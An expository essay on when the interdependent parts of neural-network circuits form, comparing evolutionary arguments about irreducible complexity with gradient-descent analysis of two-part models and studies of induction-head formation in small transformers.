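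In other cases the downstream part is older than the upstream one. A hormone carries a signal and a receptor responds to it, so the receptor is downstream. Bridgham, Carroll and Thornton (2006) traced the history of a receptor that existed before the hormone it now responds to. Its ability to bind that hormone was a by-product of its response to older, chemically similar ones. Applying the sequence inference to this pair would give the wrong order, because the receptor's present function depends on a hormone that appeared later.

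Norman Horowitz proposed in 1945 that whole chemical pathways could have grown backwards from their last step. Suppose that early cells needed a compound D and took it ready-made from their surroundings. When D ran short, cells with an enzyme that turned C into D had an advantage. When C ran short in turn, an enzyme that made C from B became valuable, and so on. The result is the pathway

A → B → C → D,

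in which the last enzyme is the oldest, although it now stops working if an earlier enzyme fails to supply C. The hypothesis requires surroundings that once contained the intermediate compounds. What matters for the order of formation is that the last enzyme always had a source of C. At first this was the environment, and later it was another enzyme.

### Experiments on how needs arise

Laboratory experiments can test parts of these accounts, but their results need careful interpretation. Barry Hall deleted the gene for galactosidase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar lactose, in the bacterium *E. coli* and then let the bacteria evolve. Another enzyme, which could already break down a little lactose, improved enough to replace it. Miller presented this as the evolution of an irreducibly complex system, since the permease, a protein that lets lactose into the cell, would be useless without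 an enzyme to break the lactose down. Behe replied that Hall had deleted only one part, that the necessary changes were small, and that Hall had added a chemical that kept the permease switched on. The evolved strains described at that stage could not grow on lactose without this chemical.

The experiment shows that selection can rebuild one part when the experimenter guarantees the other, but Behe is right that it doesn't show how a whole system could arise from nothing. Researchers similarly guarantee one part of a neural network when they clamp a computation, holding it at a fixed value while the rest of the network trains.

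Lenski and colleagues (2003) studied how complex functions evolve in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The programs evolved a complex logical function by building on simpler ones that were already rewarded. When only the complex function was rewarded, it did not evolve. This supports Behe's intuition that selection is unlikely to produce a function when no intermediate step is useful. That intuition doesn't rule out gradual evolution, however, because the useful intermediate steps can be other functions.

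Chen, Zhang and Long (2010) reported that many evolutionarily young genes in fruit flies are already essential for survival. Later researchers have disputed how common such genes are. If the finding holds for even some of these genes, a part that an organism can't live without may be a recent addition, and its importance is a poor guide to its age.

### Saphra's evolutionary view of interpretability

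Naomi Saphra has applied evolutionary reasoning of this kind to the study of language models, but not Muller's argument itself. She does not mention Muller, Behe or irreducible complexity in her two essays on the subject or in her 2025 interview. The error she criticizes, "interpretability creationism", is also broader than treating parts' dependence on each other as evidence of how they formed.

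Her essay in The Gradient draws alternative explanations from evolution. A structure in a finished model might have lost its use during training and become vestigial, like the human tailbone. Two structures might also compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell comes to rely less on its eyes. She acknowledges that gradient descent is not biological evolution and that some simple claims, such as which inputs activate a neuron, can be tested without studying how the model developed.

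She also describes a case from her own work, in which her coauthors trained text classifiers many times and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalized differently. The models in one cluster might simply not have finished moving to the other, and only checkpoints could test this possible explanation. The checkpoints showed that models near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the cluster that generalized better.

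In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra criticizes knockouts directly and describes two ways that ablating a trained model can mislead. In the first, some attention heads are useful early in training, but the model later finds a better method that doesn't rely on them. By then the rest of the network has come to depend on the heads, so removing them still does damage. This resembles Muller's 1939 description of a trait that can't be removed safely because so much of the organism depends on it, except that Saphra's heads have lost their original purpose. In the second, a component was necessary for reaching the final solution but is no longer necessary for running it. She compares it to webbing that evolved for gliding before an animal could develop wings.

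The essay's main example is a set of attention heads in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Each head links words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Across 25 models trained from different random starting points, Saphra and her coauthors found no significant correlation between the strength of this structure and either the loss or the models' grammatical ability. Changes during training were more informative. About 20,000 steps in, the structure appeared abruptly as the loss fell steeply, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Grammatical ability stayed poor when the researchers suppressed the structure during training, while promoting it made both the structure and the jump in ability appear earlier. These experiments are good evidence that the structure contributes to the ability, but they don't compare two parts of one circuit,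 so they can't show which of two interdependent heads forms first.

In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra describes image classifiers that performed better when training prevented them from developing neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. The classifiers did not need these neurons, even though their strong responses made them look important. She also warns that when removing a neuron destroys an ability, the reason may simply be that the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model, so the damage does not necessarily reveal what the neuron is for.

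### How far the analogy reaches

Muller's argument requires only that other parts keep changing after a new part arrives, and that the new part affects which changes succeed. It doesn't depend on genes, reproduction or death. Gradient descent meets both conditions, because training continues after a head takes on a role and the gradient for each weight depends on the current values of the others. A head that was only helpful at first can therefore become necessary.

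However, training does not literally add parts to a network. Every attention head exists from the first training step, with random weights, and its role forms later. Even before training, a head writes something into the residual stream, and other heads can begin to respond to it, whereas a gene that has not yet arisen has no such influence.

Orr's reason for dismissing simultaneous origins doesn't apply to gradient descent either. If two particular mutations each occur independently in one in a million births, both will occur in the same birth about once in a trillion. Gradient descent doesn't depend on such a coincidence because it adjusts all the weights at every step, which lets two parts improve together from small beginnings. Two heads may well form at the same time, but the biological debate undermines inferring this from their dependence on each other in the finished network.

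Behe's rule that selection can only choose among working systems also fails for networks. Selection can't favor a part that makes no difference to survival, though chance may spread it. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it can strengthen a head that currently contributes nothing if a small contribution would help. But the slope is zero when the head's usefulness depends entirely on a signal that is completely absent.

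The lack of a population matters most for constructive neutral evolution. An ordinary training run has only one current set of weights, so a harmless mutation can't spread by chance among rival variants. The random selection of training examples adds some noise, but weight decay may be a closer counterpart to that chance spread. This common training technique steadily shrinks weights unless the loss keeps them large. If component B makes A's ability to work alone redundant, weight decay could weaken that ability and leave A dependent on B. This hypothesis comes from biology, but biological evidence can't confirm it for networks.

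Orr compares evolution to a computer program that someone has revised many times. The finished program may need every line, yet a reader might not be able to tell which line came last, because revision tends to erase the clues. Biologists have to reconstruct the earlier versions from living relatives. Networks have a great advantage here, because a researcher can save the versions during training and train the network again with one thing changed. Saphra notes in Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still. Small transformers don't have this problem, and they are large enough to contain an induction circuit.

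## Why parts that need each other can grow at the same time

A circuit can form even when neither of its parts lowers the loss without the other. A model with only two parameters is enough to explain how this happens and to test what a knockout of the finished pair reveals about the order in which the parts formed.

### Two parts and their product

Let a be the strength of the upstream part and b the strength of the downstream part. Suppose the circuit outputs the product ab, the correct output is 1, and training minimizes the loss

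L = ½(1 − ab)².

If either strength, a or b, is zero, the output is zero. In the attention score eₙ · (M P eⱼ₋₁), the previous-token head's matrix P corresponds to a and the induction head's matrix M to b.

If the steps of gradient descent are very small, we can treat training as continuous and measure time t as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the setting that controls step size. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of t is 100 steps. Differentiating the loss gives

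da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Both equations contain the factor 1 − ab, which is the remaining error. The other factor is the partner's strength, so a grows at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. This is learning-signal dependence in both directions. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it the dynamical feedback principle and use it to explain several kinds of sudden improvement in neural networks.

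If both strengths are exactly zero, both rates are zero and training never starts. But this point is not a minimum of the loss. Close to it,

L ≈ ½ − ab,

so the loss falls if a and b move away from zero in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle. Near it, the sum a + b grows like eᵗ while the difference a − b shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. Any start with a nonzero sum therefore escapes, and random starting weights almost never sum to exactly zero.

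The two strengths don't need to start with the same sign. If a is 0.01 and b is −0.005, their product is negative and the pair does slight harm at first. But their sum is positive, so b rises through zero at about t = 0.55, and then the two grow together. If the sum is negative, both end up negative, and the pair works just as well because the product is still 1.

The co-emergence inference equates a weak partner with an absent one. When both strengths are 0.01, the loss is 0.4999, compared with 0.5 when either part is missing. The benefit is tiny, but any slope in the loss is enough for gradient descent to strengthen both parts.

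The equations also contain a quantity that never changes. Multiplying the first by a and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, ab(1 − ab), so

a² − b² = constant.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, trace this to a symmetry in which doubling a and halving b leaves the product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The starting values set the constant, which determines how unequal the two parts will be at the end.

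### A plateau and then a fast rise

Suppose both parts start at 0.01. The constant is zero, so a and b stay equal throughout. Writing u for the product ab, the two equations reduce to

du/dt = 2u(1 − u),

whose solution is

u(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/u₀ − 1)e⁻²ᵗ), with u₀ = 0.0001.

This is the S-shaped logistic curve, which also describes a population growing toward a limit.

| t | a and b | Product ab | Loss |
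|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The product reaches 10% of its final value at about t = 3.5 and 90% at about t = 5.7. By t = 3 each part is twenty times as strong as it was at the start, yet the loss has fallen by only 8%. Someone watching only the loss would conclude that little had happened, although both parts had been growing exponentially.

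A smaller start makes the plateau longer but doesn't make the rise steeper. From 0.001, the product reaches 10% at about t = 5.8 and 90% at about t = 8.0. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units of time in both cases.

The plateau comes from the interaction between the parts. A single part c with loss ½(1 − c)² follows dc/dt = 1 − c, so it grows fastest at the beginning. Starting from zero, it reaches 10% at about t = 0.1 and 90% at about t = 2.3.

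### Three histories with the same knockout result

Suppose the upstream part is already at full strength when the downstream part begins to grow, perhaps because it had another use. Then a = 1 and b = 0. Initially, b grows at rate 1 and a doesn't grow, because b is still zero. As b becomes stronger, a starts to grow too.

The constant a² − b² is now 1, and the product follows

du/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − u) = √(1 + 4u²) (1 − u).

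Its initial speed is 1, so there is no plateau, and it reaches 90% at about t = 1.5. Training ends where ab = 1 and a² − b² = 1, which gives a ≈ 1.27 and b ≈ 0.79. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1 instead swaps the two parts but does not change the loss curve.

| | Both parts start small | Upstream part has a head start | Downstream part has a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (a, b) | 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
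| Product reaches 10% | t ≈ 3.5 | t ≈ 0.1 | t ≈ 0.1 |
| Product reaches 90% | t ≈ 5.7 | t ≈ 1.5 | t ≈ 1.5 |
| End (a, b) | 1, 1 | 1.27, 0.79 | 0.79, 1.27 |
| Final loss with a set to zero | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Final loss with b set to zero | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In all three finished networks, zeroing either part raises the loss from 0 to ½, as expected when both parts are necessary. Halving either part's strength makes the product ½ and the loss ⅛, again in all three. The parts grew together in one run, the upstream part was there first in another, and the downstream part was there first in the third, but no experiment that rescales a part can distinguish these runs.

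Repeating the knockout throughout training doesn't help either. At any moment, removing a part raises the loss by

½ − ½(1 − ab)²,

whichever of the two it is. The two damage curves therefore coincide at every checkpoint, even in the run where the upstream part was at full strength before the downstream part existed. A researcher who counted a part as formed once the network used it would conclude that the parts formed together in all three runs. To see the difference, one has to measure a and b separately during training.

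Because a² − b² keeps its initial value, a large head start leaves a difference in the final sizes, but a smaller one leaves almost none. When a starts at 0.1 and b at 0, their product reaches 10% of its final value at about t = 1.9 and 90% at about t = 4.1, and a and b finish at about 1.0025 and 0.9975. Only the upstream part, a, was present at the start of this run, but it did most of its growing alongside b.

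### From linear networks to induction heads

The two equations come from research on linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Saxe and colleagues studied one with two layers. From suitable starting values, it splits into independent pairs of numbers (a, b), one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. Each pair follows the equations above, but with 1 replaced by s, the strength of its pattern in the data.

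The researchers compared the resulting S-curves with simulations on tree-structured artificial data. The curves roughly matched those of a linear network that started from small random weights and those of a network with nonlinear units. The researchers warn that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

Their result also matters for the opposite inference, from order to dependence. A pair reaches half its final value at

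t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

If two pairs both start with a product of 0.0001, the one with s = 1 reaches half its final value at about t = 4.6, and the one with s = 0.5 at about t = 8.5. The stronger pair nearly finishes before the weaker one makes visible progress, even though neither needs the other. So one structure can reliably appear after another only because it learns more slowly.

Even this order depends on the starting values. If the weaker pair starts with a product of 0.05, it reaches its halfway point at about t = 2.2, before the stronger pair. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that with unequal starting values, a network is no longer guaranteed to learn its patterns one after another.

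Jermyn and Shlegeris connected the idea to circuits in 2022. Singh and colleagues cite them for the claim that several interacting components often cause a plateau followed by an abrupt drop in the loss. They also extend Jermyn and Shlegeris's toy model to three factors, then apply it to induction circuits. The loss of the transformer that Singh and colleagues trained stays near 0.69 while the transformer guesses between the two labels in the sequence, then falls suddenly. They suggest that this plateau may indicate a saddle. The shape of the loss curve can't confirm this on its own, but the two-part model predicts that shape when both parts start out weak.

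### When a part has a direction as well as a size

Real components are not single numbers. The matrices P and M each contain many weights, and a component can be large and still do the wrong thing. The simplest way to include this is to replace each strength with a vector, so that a and b must match two target vectors, α and β. With the corresponding squared error, the upstream vector follows

da/dt = α(β · b) − a|b|².

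The first term moves a toward its target, but only to the extent that b already points toward its own. The second term shrinks a. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to any given target, so the shrinking dominates at first and removes the parts of a and b that point the wrong way. The loss falls a little and levels off. Meanwhile, the small parts that point toward the targets strengthen each other and eventually produce the same S-shaped improvement as before.

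Direction also breaks the symmetry between the two kinds of head start. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a network whose upstream part is a vector and whose downstream part is a single number:

- If the downstream part starts out much larger, the upstream vector quickly turns in the right direction. The output then approaches its target exponentially, without a plateau.
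- If the upstream vector starts out much larger but points mostly the wrong way, the downstream part quickly settles at the best value it can reach with that direction. The upstream vector then turns very slowly, and the greater the imbalance, the longer this takes.

For a target of length 1 and an imbalance of 10 in the conserved quantity, their equations imply that the cosine of the angle between the upstream vector and its target takes about 30 time units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. An imbalance of 20 doubles that time. The upstream head start of a = 1 in the table above produced fast learning only because a is a single number, with no direction to learn.

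In the two-number model, the product initially grows at a speed of about a² + b², so a long plateau in the loss means that both parts were small. In the model of Kunin and colleagues, a large upstream part that points the wrong way also causes a plateau. A plateau is therefore evidence that no well-matched part was already in place, but a strong part could still have formed earlier for some other purpose.

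Other work confirms that the starting balance between layers has a large effect on learning. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) found exact solutions for a wider class of two-layer linear networks and varied the relative size of the layers. Learning changed from S-shaped to exponential as the layers became less balanced. They also proved that in very wide networks, LeCun initialization, a common rule for choosing random starting weights, comes close to a balanced or unbalanced starting point, depending on the sizes of the layers.

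Kunin and colleagues found that linear networks learn useful internal features rapidly only when their layers start out balanced. In nonlinear networks, starting the later layers with larger weights could speed up this learning by concentrating it in the earlier layers. The same kind of imbalance also shortened the delay before a transformer generalized on modular arithmetic. However, that experiment changed the balance between layers, not between two heads of one circuit, so it doesn't show which of two interdependent heads would form first.

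### How far the model applies to a transformer

Of the model's simplifications, the squared error matters least. For any loss that depends only on ab, each part still learns at a rate proportional to the other's strength, and a² − b² still stays constant. For a choice between two labels, a more realistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵃᵇ). It equals 0.69 when either part is zero, because the network then gives both labels equal probability, and it has the same kind of saddle where both parts are zero. The parts grow away from the saddle half as fast, and their strengths never settle at finite values because a larger product always lowers the loss further.

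The optimizer matters more. Researchers usually train transformers with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a part can grow quickly even when its partner is weak. In the extreme case where every step has the same size, two parts that start at 0.01 grow in a straight line. Their product reaches 10% in about a third of the time it takes to reach 90%, compared with about 60% of the time under plain gradient descent. The parts still grow together, but the plateau takes up a smaller share of the time.

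Small, balanced starting values are also an assumption. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) calls balance a crucial assumption behind an exact solution that Fukumizu published in 1998, and notes that standard initialization doesn't automatically satisfy it. Saxe and colleagues defend balance as a reasonable approximation because the random weights into and out of a hidden layer form vectors of similar length. This argument is weaker for two attention heads, since one can already have learned another task by the time the other becomes useful.

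Weight decay can reduce an imbalance later in training. For linear networks, *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a result by Kobayashi and colleagues that weight decay drives the imbalance between adjacent layers to zero exponentially fast. In the two-number model, weight decay of strength λ makes a² − b² shrink like exp(−2λt). If λ is 0.01, half the imbalance is gone by about t = 35. The pair with an upstream head start has finished most of its learning long before then, so weight decay hardly affects the order in which its parts grew. But it does remove the evidence of that order from the final strengths, which by t = 150 are about 1.01 and 0.98, almost the same as in a pair that started in balance.

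Without weight decay, an imbalance between layers can persist. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports training two- and four-layer linear networks from unbalanced starts. The layers became more balanced relative to the size of the weights, but mostly because the weights grew rather than because the absolute difference shrank. They never became as balanced as the layers of networks that started balanced.

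Some evidence suggests that a similar conservation law holds inside a transformer. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) describes an experiment on one attention head in a model trained on IMDb, a dataset of film reviews. Over 50 steps of gradient descent, without momentum or weight decay, a quantity that compares the head's query and key matrices stayed approximately constant. Its drift grew with the square of the learning rate, as the theory predicts for steps of finite size.

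That result concerns two matrices in the same head, which affect the attention scores only through their product. The matrices P and M of the induction circuit belong to different heads and don't meet this condition. Doubling P and halving M would change the terms in the attention score that the two-number model leaves out.

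## Why the downstream part can form before the upstream part

Unlike the parts of the two-number model, the two heads of an induction circuit are not interchangeable. When the network runs, information passes through the previous-token head and then through the induction head. During training the gradient travels the other way, so any learning signal that the previous-token head gets from the circuit has already passed through the induction head. The induction head, which is the downstream part, can therefore form first, and its weights have been found to form first in some small transformers.

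### Forward dependence and backward dependence

Suppose an upstream part f has one weight p, a downstream part g has one weight q, and the network's output is y = g(f(x)). The chain rule, which gives the derivative of one function applied to the result of another, yields

dL/dp = L′(y) · g′(f(x)) · ∂f/∂p

dL/dq = L′(y) · ∂g/∂q.

The factor g′(f(x)) is the downstream part's response to a small change in its input. If that response is zero, the gradient for p is zero, however badly f performs. If g is still random, the gradient pushes p toward values that lower the loss for that random g. The gradient for q doesn't contain this factor and depends on f only through g's input, so q can improve as soon as that input carries some useful information, even if f has learned nothing.

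The same calculation works for the induction circuit. Let O be the induction head's value and output matrices combined, which turn an attended token into a prediction. Let uₖ be the vector for token k at the output, and Aⱼ the proportion of attention that goes to position j. The head adds

ℓₖ = Σⱼ Aⱼ oⱼ, with oⱼ = uₖ · (O eⱼ),

to the score of token k, and Aⱼ depends on the familiar term eₙ · (M P eⱼ₋₁). The table gives the effect of a small change in one matrix while the others stay fixed.

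| Matrix that changes | Change in the score of token k | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|
| O | Σⱼ Aⱼ uₖ · (dO eⱼ) | some attention on the right position |
| M | Σⱼ Aⱼ (oⱼ − ℓₖ) eₙ · (dM P eⱼ₋₁) | a useful O, and some information about predecessors |
| P | Σⱼ Aⱼ (oⱼ − ℓₖ) eₙ · (M dP eⱼ₋₁) | a useful O and a useful M |

The factor oⱼ − ℓₖ is positive if more attention to position j would raise the score of token k. When O is random, this factor is no more likely to be positive at the right position than at a wrong one, so training doesn't consistently move attention toward any position. O can get a consistent training signal without M or P.

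In the last two rows, M and P need each other, but the formula assumes that the previous-token head already attends to the right place. In practice, the head has to learn that too. With small random weights, every attention score is near zero, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the positions it can see. An untrained first-layer head therefore writes an average of all the tokens so far, including the predecessor, and M can begin to learn from that average. An untrained M gives the first layer no comparable help, because it doesn't yet respond to a matching token any differently from other tokens.

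### A circuit that learned from the output backwards

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) tested this on artificial text. The researchers generated sequences of 256 characters from a bigram model, in which the next character depends only on the current one, using frequencies from a small Shakespeare dataset with 65 distinct characters. The exceptions were a few trigger characters, each of which was always followed by the same output character within a sequence. The researchers drew these outputs anew for each sequence, so "b" might follow every "a" in one sequence and "s" might follow every "a" in the next.

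A model can learn the ordinary transitions once, but it has to find the triggers' outputs in each sequence. After those outputs had first appeared, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted them with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

To see which weights learned what, the researchers built a simpler two-layer model with one head per layer and froze much of it at its random starting values.

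| Component | Role in the circuit | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Token, position and output embeddings | represent characters and positions | random, frozen |
| First-layer attention matrix | directs attention to the previous position | trained |
| First-layer value and output matrices (P) | copy the attended character forward | random, frozen |
| Second-layer attention matrix (M) | matches the current character to the copied predecessor | trained |
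| Second-layer value matrix | passes on the attended character | random, frozen |
| Second-layer output matrix | turns the attended character into a prediction | trained |
| Feed-forward layer | stores the ordinary transitions | trained |

The query matrices are also set to the identity, so one matrix in each layer determines where the head attends. A frozen random matrix can still copy information. In a space with many dimensions (128 here), it turns each character's vector into a new one of about the same length that is almost perpendicular to all the others. The trained matrices can learn to use this new vector to identify the character.

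A memory recall probe measured each trained attention or output matrix. For the second-layer attention matrix, the probe supplies the code for "the predecessor was a" and checks whether the matrix matches it most strongly with "a". The score is the fraction of pairs the matrix gets right. A matrix with a good score has formed in the sense that its weights hold the computation, even if the rest of the network is still sending it useless input.

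In their main experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on trigger outputs that the model could in principle predict. They froze some of the matrices until iteration 300. The second-layer output matrix learned the right associations while both attention matrices were still random. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned these associations. The output matrix belongs to the induction head, which is the downstream component, so part of that component had to form before the upstream one could start.

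The order of the two attention matrices is less certain. The second-layer matrix was easier to train with the first-layer matrix frozen than the other way round, which the researchers say suggests that the second layer forms first. But training both together seemed to work even better, possibly because progress in each helped the other. This resembles the mutual growth in the two-number model, with a small advantage for the downstream matrix.

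Freezing tests learning-signal dependence directly by showing which parts can learn without which others. It doesn't show when the parts form in an ordinary run, where nothing is frozen. When all the parts trained together, the model learned the ordinary transitions first. The output matrix's recall also improved quickly, but predictions of trigger outputs improved only mildly. The complete mechanism took longer to form, probably because the attention matrices learned more slowly.

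Even within a single matrix, some parts formed faster than others. The first-layer attention matrix learned to find the previous position much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. The researchers attribute this to the triggers, which usually first appear early in a sequence, so most of the gradient comes from those positions. Giving "the previous-token head" a single formation date would hide this difference.

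Components outside the circuit also affected its learning signal. When the researchers drew the triggers' outputs from the ordinary transition frequencies instead of uniformly, the second layer's output and attention matrices learned their associations less well, while the first-layer attention matrix learned about as well as before. The researchers suggest that the feed-forward layer already predicted many of these outputs, leaving less error for the induction head to correct.

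### How each step prepares the next

Bietti and colleagues also calculated the gradients for a simpler version of the task, in which there is one trigger and the model predicts at the trigger's second appearance. Their calculation explains how a downstream matrix can learn before its input is correct.

1. **The output matrix.** With even attention, the induction head receives an average of all the characters so far. The correct output is always among them, while the other characters are no more common than they would be if a different output were correct. Averaged over many sequences, the gradient therefore strengthens the link from each character to a prediction of that same character.

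2. **The second-layer attention matrix.** The output matrix now makes attention to the correct character useful, so the gradient can look for what distinguishes that position. Suppose the trigger first appears at position 127 of 256 and its output at position 128. The first layer still writes averages, so the trigger makes up 1/128 of what it writes at position 128. Across all positions, the trigger's average share is only about 1/360. The gradient therefore strengthens the match between the current character and traces of the same character elsewhere.

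3. **The first-layer attention matrix.** Write α for the strength of the output matrix's associations and α′ for the strength of the second-layer matches. The gradient that makes position t attend to position t − 1 is then proportional to αα′. It vanishes if either is zero. If both are positive, it favors the previous position because the trigger always comes immediately before its output.

After the second step, two of the three matrices hold the right associations, but the model's predictions are still often close to chance. Every position after the trigger's first appearance contains a trace of it, so the induction head attends to all of them, and the most likely prediction is the trigger. Someone looking for the induction pattern at this stage would find no induction head, even though testing the weights would show that most of it has formed.

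The calculation also shows why the output matrix can form before a previous-token head exists, despite the objection that each part needs the other first. The matrix needs only a mixture that contains the correct character. Similarly, in Horowitz's hypothesis about chemical pathways, the last step can form first because the surroundings already supply what it needs.

### What an unfinished induction head can do

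An induction head with a trained output matrix and even attention is a bag-of-words predictor. It raises each token's score according to how often the token has appeared, ignoring order. This helps a little on the trigger task. Suppose a sequence has so far used only 20 of the 65 characters, all equally often. Spreading probability evenly over those 20 instead of all 65 would lower the model's loss on a trigger's output from ln 65 ≈ 4.17 to ln 20 ≈ 3.00. The model would still be right only one time in 20, so the benefit that starts the downstream part growing can be hard to see in accuracy.

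The benefit shrinks in longer contexts because most characters have appeared. In the simplified calculation, the bag-of-words predictions stay near chance because nothing distinguishes the correct character from the others in the sequence. But the slope is still reliable when averaged over many sequences. In a related test, Bietti and colleagues found that averaging over a handful of batches, or tens of thousands of characters, was enough to give a useful signal.

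Bag-of-words prediction helps much more in a task where some tokens are common throughout a sequence. In such a task, the unfinished head produces a visible stage of learning.

### Uniform, unigram and bigram stages

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new chain with randomly chosen transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence. The chains usually had two or three states, and the sequences were usually 100 tokens long.

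The best method is to find every earlier occurrence of the current token and count what followed. If token i has had Nᵢ successors, of which cᵢⱼ were token j, and there are k possible tokens, the estimate for j is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k).

Suppose there are three tokens and the current one is token 2. If token 2 has had 28 successors and 20 were token 1, the bigram estimate for token 1, which uses pairs of neighboring tokens, is 21/31, or about 0.68. The unigram estimate ignores the current token and uses overall frequencies, so it is about 0.40 if token 1 makes up 40% of the sequence. A model that uses neither estimate assigns token 1 a probability of 0.33.

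The two-layer transformers began with uniform predictions, quickly moved to unigram predictions, stayed near that level for a long time, and then rapidly improved to nearly optimal bigram predictions. Ten runs from different random seeds followed this pattern, though the changes came at different times. One-layer transformers did not improve noticeably beyond the unigram level, even with eight times as much training.

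By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Together, the layers formed an induction circuit that averages over all the matches. The second layer can produce the unigram stage's predictions by attending roughly evenly to the tokens in the context.

To explain the plateau, the researchers analyzed a minimal model with two sets of trainable weights. A vector v determines how far back the first layer attends, where v₁ is the weight on the current token, v₂ the weight on the previous one, and so on. A matrix W determines which tokens the second layer matches. In the finished circuit, v₂ dominates and W matches each token only with itself. All the weights start equal, and both layers train at once.

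At the first gradient step, W already moves in the right direction. For chains with two states, the entries that match a token with itself grow about four times as fast as the others. The first layer gets much poorer guidance. To leading order, its weight vⱼ grows in proportion to

(t − j + 1)(t − j + 2) / 2,

where t is the length of the sequence. With 100 tokens this is 5,050 for the current token and 4,950 for the previous one, so the first step slightly favors the wrong position.

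At the second step, the gradient for v gains a term proportional to the difference between W's matching and non-matching entries, which would be zero if those entries were equal. For long sequences, this term makes v₂ the largest weight. Edelman and colleagues conclude that the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights. They did not freeze either layer or specify which should be learned first, so the order here follows from the calculation, although it depends on the equal starting weights.

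The evidence from the full transformers is less clear, as the researchers acknowledge. They mainly inspected attention patterns, and the second-layer weights could have formed early even if the induction pattern appeared late. The recall probes of Bietti and colleagues avoid this ambiguity.

### The early solution may delay the final one

The second layer is already useful during the unigram stage, before the circuit is complete, but this stage may also slow the circuit's formation. In the minimal model, unigram prediction requires equal entries in W and a first layer that favors the current token. The first gradient step pushes v toward favoring the current token. If W changes slowly, the model settles near the unigram solution, and the first layer gets little of the signal that would shift it to the previous token.

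Edelman and colleagues tested this by training transformers on different mixtures of two-state chains and evaluating all of them on the original task. At one extreme, the next token hardly depended on the current one, so unigram prediction was the best possible. At the other extreme, both tokens were equally common in the long run, so unigram prediction was no better than guessing. Transformers trained without a useful unigram signal learned the bigram solution much faster and had no long plateau.

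This intervention changes more than one thing. Chains with a useless unigram signal also had a stronger relationship between each token and the next, which makes the bigram solution easier to find and could explain some of the faster learning. The gradient calculation separately supports the researchers' explanation, because the term that favored the current token at the first step disappears in chains where both tokens are equally common.

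The minimal model also developed a structure that the finished circuit doesn't need. While v₂ grew, so did the weights for looking back three, five and larger odd numbers of tokens. With two states, some chains tend to repeat a token and others tend to alternate. A rule that looks back three tokens gives useful predictions for both kinds. A rule that looks back two helps when tokens repeat but hurts when they alternate, so the two effects cancel. The same pattern appeared in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. Only the previous token matters in the end, and the others gain weight only because they correlate with the answer while the circuit is unfinished.

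### When the order is part of the proof

Some mathematical results about induction heads assume an order of training. Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps are enough to learn the circuit in their simplified setting, but each step trains only one matrix, starting with the second-layer output matrix, then the second-layer attention matrix, and finally the first-layer attention matrix. The proof shows that each step can prepare the next, but it can't confirm that the second-layer attention matrix forms before the first-layer one in ordinary training, because it assumes that order.

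Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, study how a model represents position. They train the matrices in the same order as the earlier proof, with one gradient step each. In that proof, each position has its own embedding, and the previous-token association weakens at later positions. Wang and Sato prove that the association is equally strong at every position if the model represents only the distance between tokens. This result helps explain the slow learning at late positions but adds no independent evidence about which layer forms first.

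Edelman and colleagues give an intermediate kind of proof. Both layers change at each of its two steps, but the first learning rate is so small that the first layer barely moves, while the second layer changes substantially because its gradient is larger. Before the second step, they switch to a narrower set of chains and apply weight decay strong enough to erase the old weights. The proof shows that the second layer can form before the first, but ordinary training, with constant data and a constant learning rate, need not follow that order.

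Other analyses describe a different order. In *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024), for example, the upstream attention takes shape before the downstream attention becomes strong. The paper studies chains in which a token can depend on several earlier ones, extending work by Nichani and colleagues on chains where it depends on at most one. Its model has a feed-forward layer between two attention layers. During training, the feed-forward layer first learns which earlier tokens matter. Each head in the first attention layer then learns to attend to one of those tokens, and the second attention layer's parameter grows only in the last phase.

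The chain rule allows this too. A downstream part can guide the upstream part even if its response is weak, as long as the response is in the right direction. The second attention layer in the model of Chen and colleagues compares feature vectors by similarity, whereas the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues starts from random weights and has to learn which codes match. The order in which a circuit's parts form can therefore depend on how much of each part the architecture supplies in advance.

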